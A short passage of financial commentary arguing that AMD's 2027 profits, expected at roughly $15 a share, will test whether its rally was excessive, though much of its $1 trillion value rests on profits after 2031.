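Profits will be a better guide than share prices to whether the rally was excessive. AMD's 2027 results will show whether it can earn the roughly $15 a share that investors were counting on. But most of its $1 trillion value depended on profits after 2031, which would remain uncertain even after a good 2027.
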